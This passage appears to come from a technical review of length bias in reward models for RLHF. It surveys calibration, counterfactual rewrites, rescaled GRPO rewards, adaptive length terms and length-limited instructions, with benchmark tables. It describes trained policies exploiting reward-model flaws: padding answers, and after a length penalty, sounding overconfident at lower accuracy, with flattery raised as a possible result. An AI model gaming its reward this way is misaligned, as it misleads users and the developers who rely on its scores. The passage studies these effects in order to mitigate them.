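Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the best version of the calibration method raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with calibration and to 0.21 with the penalty. Reward models score on different scales, so a penalty that suits one can be far too weak or too strong for another.

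Huang and colleagues then used calibrated scores to train policies. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and ran DPO on the pairs. These are the results with one of their two reward models:

| Scores used to choose the pairs | Llama 3 8B: length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B: characters | Gemma 2 9B: length-controlled win rate | Gemma 2 9B: characters |
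|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before DPO) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original | 41.0% | 2,438 | 63.2% | 2,106 |
| Fixed penalty | 48.4% | 1,996 | 66.3% | 1,426 |
| Calibrated | 50.5% | 1,858 | 70.5% | 1,780 |

The fixed penalty achieved more than three-quarters of the gain from calibration for Llama but less than half for Gemma, and it made Gemma's answers shorter than they were before training. With calibration, Gemma's answers grew by 17%, so correcting the scores does not keep output length constant.

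Long and short answers may not be equally good, so Huang and colleagues include a constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract. In the example above, subtracting half the bias would give the long answer a lead of 0.1. The method can't determine the right constant, because scores alone don't show how much of the trend comes from longer answers being better.

### The same content at two lengths

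Another approach is to create comparisons in which length and content vary separately. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to write two kinds of variant. One kind keeps the meaning but changes the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other changes the content at roughly the same length, such as by removing details or replacing correct information.

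Suppose a reward model scores a 300-token answer A above a 100-token answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A in about 100 tokens without changing its meaning. If the reward model scores B above the shortened A, the researchers infer that A originally scored higher because it was longer, and they add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They add another pair in which A beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. The first pair teaches the reward model not to favor A's content over B's, and the second teaches it to score an answer lower when its content gets worse.

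In 47% of the pairs, changes in length reversed the reward model's preference often enough for Kim and colleagues to classify the pair as length-biased. These pairs yielded about 412,000 new training comparisons. Policies trained with the resulting reward models were compared with Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval. The best one had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Its raw win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. *ODIN*, rebuilt on the same small model, had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%.

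The reward model behind the best policy was weak. Its average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. On Chatbot Arena votes where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 24.9% for the original reward model. The new training had therefore removed a strong bias toward length without making the model good at identifying the better answer.

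The method also depends on the rewrites preserving A's content. If the shortened version of A loses a useful detail, B may win because A's content got worse. A filter checked whether the meaning had stayed the same, but the preference for B over the shortened A came from a reward model's scores, and no person compared the two.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Reinforcement learning is the last stage at which training can correct for length. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training recent models, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes the above-average answers more probable.

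Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks with length before the algorithm makes this comparison:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α · length/average length in the group).

With the chosen α of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and an answer twice as long keeps 60%. The longer answer needs an original reward about 25% higher to end up with the higher final reward. The average is taken over answers to the same prompt, so answers to a question that needs 1,000 tokens aren't penalized more than answers to one that needs 50.

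Most earlier methods subtract a penalty for length or add a bonus for brevity. A policy can then raise its score by writing very short answers, even if they are useless. If the reward is instead multiplied by a length factor, an answer that earns no reward gains nothing by being short. In the researchers' tests, additive penalties of every size they tried quickly shortened answers and lowered task rewards. Multiplication requires rewards that are never negative, since shrinking a negative reward would raise the score of a long bad answer. For chat, the researchers therefore converted each score to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with a reference answer's score.

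They tested how strong the penalty could be without discouraging good answers. They chose the largest α for which, in nearly every group, an answer with the group's best reward and average length still scored at least as well as the group's average.

The chat experiments used two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off, prompts from the Arena, and a recent Skywork reward model:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard: score | Arena-Hard: tokens | AlpacaEval: score | AlpacaEval: tokens |
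|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Qwen3-8B, ordinary training doubled the length of the answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Rescaling kept the length almost unchanged and produced a slightly higher score, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning did not need the extra length. Meng and colleagues suspected that Arena-Hard favours long answers because its scoring had no length penalty, which would make this result more impressive. However, model judges scored both benchmarks, and people might have found something missing from the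 shorter answers.

During training with rescaled rewards, answers first got longer and then shorter again. The researchers think the policy used extra length to improve its answers and later learned to do without it.

Length can also grow when no rater or reward model is involved, so a preference for longer answers in human data is only one cause. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct solutions. On the benchmark MATH500, ordinary training raised the average response from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. With rescaling, the average fell to 1,764 tokens and accuracy rose to 94.0%.

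### What open training recipes use

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers used a length-controlled form of DPO after SFT. He prints one answer from before DPO and one from after it. Despite the length control, the later answer is longer, with numbered lists and bold headings, though it contains similar information.

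Olmo 3, a more recent open model, was trained extensively on chat. According to Lambert, its developers preferred a saved version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning to the versions that model judges rated highest in chat. That choice gives less weight to the tests where long answers are most likely to score well, though it doesn't remove length from the reward.

Published recipes for reasoning models often put a length term directly in the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues list several:

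- DAPO has no penalty until a response approaches a set maximum, after which the penalty rises steadily to its limit.
- Kimi k1.5 compares responses to the same problem. The shortest gets a bonus of half a point if it is correct, and the longest loses half a point. An incorrect response can lose points for length but can't gain any for being short.
- L1-Exact penalises any departure from a target length, whether the response is too long or too short.

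DAPO's rule does not affect most responses and mainly prevents runaway length, while Kimi k1.5's rule rewards shorter responses even among those well below any limit. Li, Lou and colleagues tried the Kimi rule in their own setting and report that training collapsed.

### Which methods leave room for useful length?

In the earlier example, the useful 50-word warning won 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.39. The methods differ in how much of that lead they would keep.

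If the warning were the only reason some answers were longer, those answers would score 1.39 higher on average, and full calibration would subtract that entire advantage. Calibration works better when long answers vary in quality. If half of them contain the warning and half contain worthless padding, long answers score about 0.69 higher on average. Subtracting that average leaves answers with the warning about 0.69 above the short answers and padded answers about 0.69 below them. *ODIN* and FiMi-RM also aim for a reward unrelated to length, so they treat any overall advantage of longer answers as error, though the raters' choices work against that aim during training.

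Park and colleagues' length term subtracts the same amount for every token, useful or not. Fifty words are about 65 tokens, so with α at 0.01 the warning loses 0.65 and keeps about half of its lead. With α at 0.05, a value they used for summaries, it would lose 3.25 and the policy would learn to leave it out. An α that works for summaries could therefore be much too high for medical advice.

Rescaled rewards are more flexible because the length penalty depends on the prompt. If answers average 200 words, one of 225 words needs a reward about 6% higher than one of 175 words to score higher after rescaling. A good warning could easily raise the reward by that much. SimPO doesn't penalize extra words, and if raters consistently choose answers with warnings, it can still make those answers more probable.

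Kim and colleagues' method comes closest to separating detail from verbosity. A rewrite that preserves an answer's meaning has to keep the warning, and a variant without it should count as worse content. In principle, the reward model would learn to give higher scores for the warning but not for the padding. But the researchers started only from pairs in which the longer answer had won, so the new comparisons correct a preference for long answers but not for short ones.

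That one-sidedness matters for joint training, where short demonstrations can leave a length penalty in the reward even after a developer balances the comparisons. A per-token penalty would add to it. Calibration would remove it, because it subtracts any length trend, upward or downward. These experiments all used rewards learned from comparisons or checks of correctness, so calibration is still untested on a jointly trained reward.

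## What is lost when length is removed, and can wanted length be kept?

Removing length from a reward can overcorrect, so that useful long answers lose to worse short ones. It can also lead the policy to exploit some other feature once length no longer raises the reward. Researchers have found evidence of both problems, and some have tried to keep length where people want it.

### Errors on pairs where raters chose the longer answer

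Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT's comparisons. They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on length-balanced pairs, one with *ODIN*'s separate heads for quality and length, and an adaptive one of their own. They then counted errors separately for pairs in which raters had chosen the longer answer and pairs in which they had chosen the shorter one:

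| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

The last column is an estimate from the other three, which imply that raters chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs.

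Length balancing and *ODIN* both more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Part of this increase comes from how Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs. A reward model that picks the longer answer less often will make more errors where the longer one won, unless it also gets much better at judging content. The lower overall accuracy doesn't prove that good answers lost either, because it counts the raters' choice as correct even when they chose a padded answer. But the last column does show that the two standard corrections overshot, since the ordinary model picked the longer answer more often than raters did and the corrected models picked it less often.

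The policies trained with these reward models give some evidence of a real loss. Answers from the length-balanced policy averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model and 261 for the ordinary policy. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers to the length-balanced policy's by 45% to 25%, with the rest ties. *ODIN*'s policy averaged 206 tokens and lost to the ordinary policy by 31% to 28%. It lost by 40% to 26% on prompts where raters had chosen the longer answer, and won by 30% to 22% on the others. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, but that wouldn't explain why *ODIN*'s shorter answers won on one set of prompts and lost on the other.

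### Correct answers that lose because they are long

Overcorrection is easier to recognise in mathematics, because an answer can get longer and stay correct. Fein and colleagues had a Llama model make 100 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long with the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

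They measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
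| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and its 83.7% came from a preference for length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. A reader might want 171 words rather than 477 for a school problem, so some penalty for the long version is reasonable. But the penalty should not be large enough to favor a wrong solution, and AllenAI's model chose the wrong one 44% of the time.

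The last column shows their remedy. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for length. They then removed the part of each answer's activations along this direction. This weakened both DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and the newer models' preference for short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

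A length reward can also penalise correct answers without a faulty reward model. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on a family of reasoning models, analyses a rule that gives an incorrect solution 0, a correct one 1 if it is no longer than the median correct solution, and a longer correct one 0.5. Every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one, but GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If a fraction p of the solutions is correct, the average is about 0.75p, which exceeds 0.5 once p is above two-thirds. With 16 solutions, 11 correct ones are enough. Training then lowers the probability of every long correct solution on the problems the model solves most reliably. The report's remedy is to raise any negative adjustment for a correct solution to zero, which removes the penalty on long correct solutions while still rewarding short ones.

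### A length penalty that raised confidence and lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a penalty shortens a policy's answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer raises its reward by 2.7 points.

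| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. The model answered them in its own words and gave a probability that each answer was right. The fourth row gives the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated probability than an incorrect one, where 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative. MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

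The policy trained without a penalty was about as accurate and as confident as the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. With the strongest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 percentage points to 43. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

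Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which training stops exploiting one flaw in the reward and starts exploiting another. They suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, since removing a hedge shortens the answer and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Another result from Fein and colleagues supports the point about confidence. When they opened the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points.

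This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because removing a hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The researchers did not measure whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence. The fall in accuracy is statistically clear at λ = 8, but its size is uncertain (the 95% interval for the 0.41 is 0.29 to 0.52), and the changes at λ = 4 are within the noise. All the runs used the same small policy, set of prompts and reward model. That reward model had already penalised verbose solutions in the mathematics test, so the extra penalty may have been especially harmful.

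A penalty on length could also favour flattery, because disagreeing with someone takes some explanation. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training experiment, however, the policy's tendency to give in when a user challenged its answer did not change significantly.

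### No correlation overall, but one within each prompt

A correction can also appear to remove length bias when it has only changed where the bias occurs. Lamparth and colleagues took the five reward models from the mathematics test and used them to retest Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which subtracts the average score for answers of a given length. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. Across all the answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

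A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Question | Answer length | Original score | Score after removing the trend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to answer briefly | 100 words | 1 | 2.2 |
| Easy to answer briefly | 200 words | 1 | 1.4 |
| Needs a long answer | 300 words | 3 | 2.6 |
| Needs a long answer | 400 words | 3 | 1.8 |

Training and best-of-several selection compare answers to the same question. The original reward has no length bias in these comparisons, because it gives both answers to each question the same score. Across all four answers, though, the score rises by 0.8 per 100 words, because the question with longer answers also has better ones. Subtracting that trend brings the overall correlation between score and length to zero, but it also gives the shorter answer to each question the higher score, so training and selection would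 now favour short answers.

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to AlpacaEval prompts, although three of them had favoured longer ones before. On mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after calibration. The practical effects were mostly small. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the calibrated picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the original picks. The largest drop was in mathematics, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

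Removing the length direction worked better than calibration. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models, and the answers it picked won more than half of the comparisons for four of them. But Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were comparing a rival method with their own. They also tested calibration at only one strength, although Huang and colleagues let developers adjust it.

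### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the damage

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on existing answers. Suppose that length and accuracy are unrelated in these answers, and that the uncorrected reward model adds points for both. A correction removes the points for length. The correction looks perfect on these answers, since the reward no longer depends on length and still depends on accuracy as much as before.

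Training with the corrected reward can harm one policy and help another. If a policy writes long answers when it works carefully through a question, rewarding length also makes it more accurate, and removing the points for length harms it. Removing them helps a policy whose long answers come from rambling and making mistakes, because rewarding length had been making it less accurate. The test scores are identical in both cases because neither policy wrote the test answers.

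In the simple setting that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proof, where the features follow normal distributions and the reward adds them up, the effect is

change in average quality = −w · Cov(length, quality)/β,

where w is the number of points per unit of length that the correction removes, and the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. With w and β at 1, a covariance of 0.5 lowers quality by 0.5 and a covariance of −0.5 raises it by 0.5. The same formula gives the change in confidence or any other feature. If a policy's longer answers are the more hesitant ones, removing the reward for length makes it sound more confident.

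The researchers construct four reference policies. The same correction succeeds on one, succeeds with a side effect on another, does harm with a side effect on a third, and goes too far on the fourth. Any score computed on the test set is the same for all four, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each test answer. Adding answers or features to the test set doesn't help unless the answers come from the reference policy itself. In that case, a developer can give more weight to answers that training will make more likely, although this is unreliable if training leads to answers the reference policy rarely writes.

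The practical remedy is to train a policy with and without the correction, or at least have each reward model choose among a policy's answers, and then compare the results for accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting rewards and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. The corrections may still have worked, since twelve of the papers showed better results from the trained policy, but those twelve did not measure what else had changed.

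### Restoring length where the question calls for it

The adaptive reward model of Bu and colleagues starts with *ODIN*'s two heads but keeps the length head after training. A third head reads only the prompt and sets how much length should count:

reward = quality score + g(prompt) · length score.

A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old could get a high value of g, while a question about what makes garlic spicy could get a low one. The reward model learns g from the raters' choices, without labels on the prompts, by finding which kinds of prompt go with longer preferred answers.

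On WebGPT, this reward model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one and picked the longer answer about as often as raters did. The policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, 33 fewer than the ordinary policy's. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time. It won both where raters had chosen longer answers and where they had chosen shorter ones. Across several Reddit forums, the reward model's reliance on length also followed the relation between length and human ratings more closely than *ODIN*'s did.

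The adaptive model's advantage over an uncorrected reward model may not be general. In four further tests, on other datasets or with other base models, it always beat length balancing and *ODIN* but was less accurate than the uncorrected model in three. The method also restores any length that raters rewarded. If padded legal advice impressed them, g would be high for legal questions, just as it would be if those questions needed detail.

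Where a program can check the answers, the reward for length can depend on accuracy instead of taste. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the accuracy of a model's short and long attempts at each question. The reward adds a bonus for length if the long attempts are more accurate and subtracts a penalty if the short ones are. If there is no difference, length doesn't affect the reward. The bonus can be as large as the reward for being correct, so an incorrect response of the maximum length would score as much as a very short correct one. Most chat questions have no such check, so a developer would need other evidence that the longer answer had helped.

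### Asking for a length

A prompt often doesn't say how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that this ambiguity is the underlying problem and that developers should train models to follow stated limits. The method turns ordinary comparisons into comparisons with limits. Suppose raters preferred a 120-word answer to a 60-word one:

- With a limit of 130 words, both answers comply, and the 120-word answer still wins.
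- With a limit of 90 words, the 120-word answer breaks it, and the 60-word answer wins.

If raters preferred the shorter answer, that answer wins under either kind of limit. The researchers made 5,954 new comparisons from 3,200 existing ones and trained models on both sets with DPO. When prompts included a length limit, these models broke fewer limits and won more comparisons than existing models.

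Existing models needed the training, since GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limits 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37% and Llama 3 70B 10%. The researchers set each limit to the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to the same prompt without a limit. Those models date from 2024, but length can still be hard to control. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded the requested word range in 744 of 800 descriptions before it had any training for the task.

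Obeying a length limit doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Asked for help with handwriting in at most 20 words, one of the trained models wrote 12 words that offered help but gave no advice. With a limit of 40 words, it gave several tips in 31. Cutting an answer off is worse than planning a short one. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that makes a model more likely to stop as its answer grows, but checks that the text is complete. The shortened answers scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for the normal answers and 6.46 for normal answers cut to the same length.

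Some products offer a verbosity setting instead of a word limit. *Class ResponseTextConfig*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Java library, lists low, medium and high verbosity. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists five levels. These settings let people with different tastes get answers of different lengths from one model, though the model still has to determine how long a "low" answer should be for a given question.

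Stated limits could also reduce the conflict in joint training. If demonstration writers had to stay under 50 words, the developer could put that limit in the prompt. The policy would then write short answers to those prompts too, so its answers and the demonstrations would differ little in length. The reward model would learn from the demonstrations what a good short answer looks like, without learning that short answers are better in general.

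### Rating length separately from quality

Raters can also score several qualities of each answer. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, for example, have separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can fit a reward model to each rating and then choose how much weight to give verbosity, or change that weight for different users, without collecting new data.

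However, Lamparth and colleagues note that separate ratings are correlated. A rater who takes length as a sign of care may give a padded answer 4 for helpfulness where a careful reader would give 3. If the developer ignores the verbosity score, the extra point stays in the reward. Subtracting a fixed amount for verbosity would remove it, but would also take the same amount from an answer that needed the words. Separate ratings are most useful when some pairs of answers differ only in padding, because the developer can then check how far padding raises the helpfulness score.

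### One quality term and two length terms

A similar separation could help with demonstrations and comparisons. The model below is a proposal, and none of the studies described here tests it. Writers and raters share a quality term q, but each group has its own weight on length:

writers' reward = q(x, y) + θ_W · length

raters' reward = q(x, y) + θ_R · length.

The demonstration part of the joint objective would use the writers' reward, and the Bradley–Terry part would use the raters'. In the earlier example where the reward depended only on length, demonstrations alone gave a weight of −0.50 per 100 tokens and comparisons alone gave +0.41, so a single reward had to use a weight between them. With two weights, the model can fit both groups, and how long answers should be no longer depends on the size of the two datasets. The developer would train the policy on q plus a length term chosen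 for the purpose.

But q itself may depend on length, because useful content takes words. If q rises by some amount per 100 tokens and both length weights fall by the same amount, the model fits the data exactly as well as before:

| Interpretation | q per 100 tokens | θ_W | θ_R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writers stop too soon, and raters are right | +0.41 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Both are partly wrong | 0 | −0.50 | +0.41 |
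| Writers are right, and raters reward too much | −0.50 | 0 | +0.91 |

Demonstrations and comparisons reveal only the difference between the two weights, which is 0.91. More of the same data would measure that difference more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

Pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths would supply the missing information. If q measures only content, it is equal for both answers in a pair, so the raters' choices depend on θ_R alone. Suppose raters choose the padded version 55% of the time when it is 100 tokens longer. Then θ_R is 0.20, and the remaining 0.21 of the raters' preference comes from content that longer answers tend to include. The writers' weight becomes −0.71. People would have to check that the padding leaves the content unchanged, since an editing model can alter it by accident.

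The writers' weight also depends on how long the reference policy's answers are, as in the earlier example, so a developer would have to keep the reference fixed when comparing groups of writers. In the experiment suggested earlier, the same people write and rate answers to the same questions, and half the writers get help. This would show how much of the weight comes from the effort of writing.

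Even then, neither weight would be right for training. Writers' effort and raters' liking for padding are both poor guides to what a reader needs, and q measures only how much the content is worth, not how much reading it requires. The length term for the final reward would have to come from people who had used the answers and vary with the question, as g does in the adaptive reward model.
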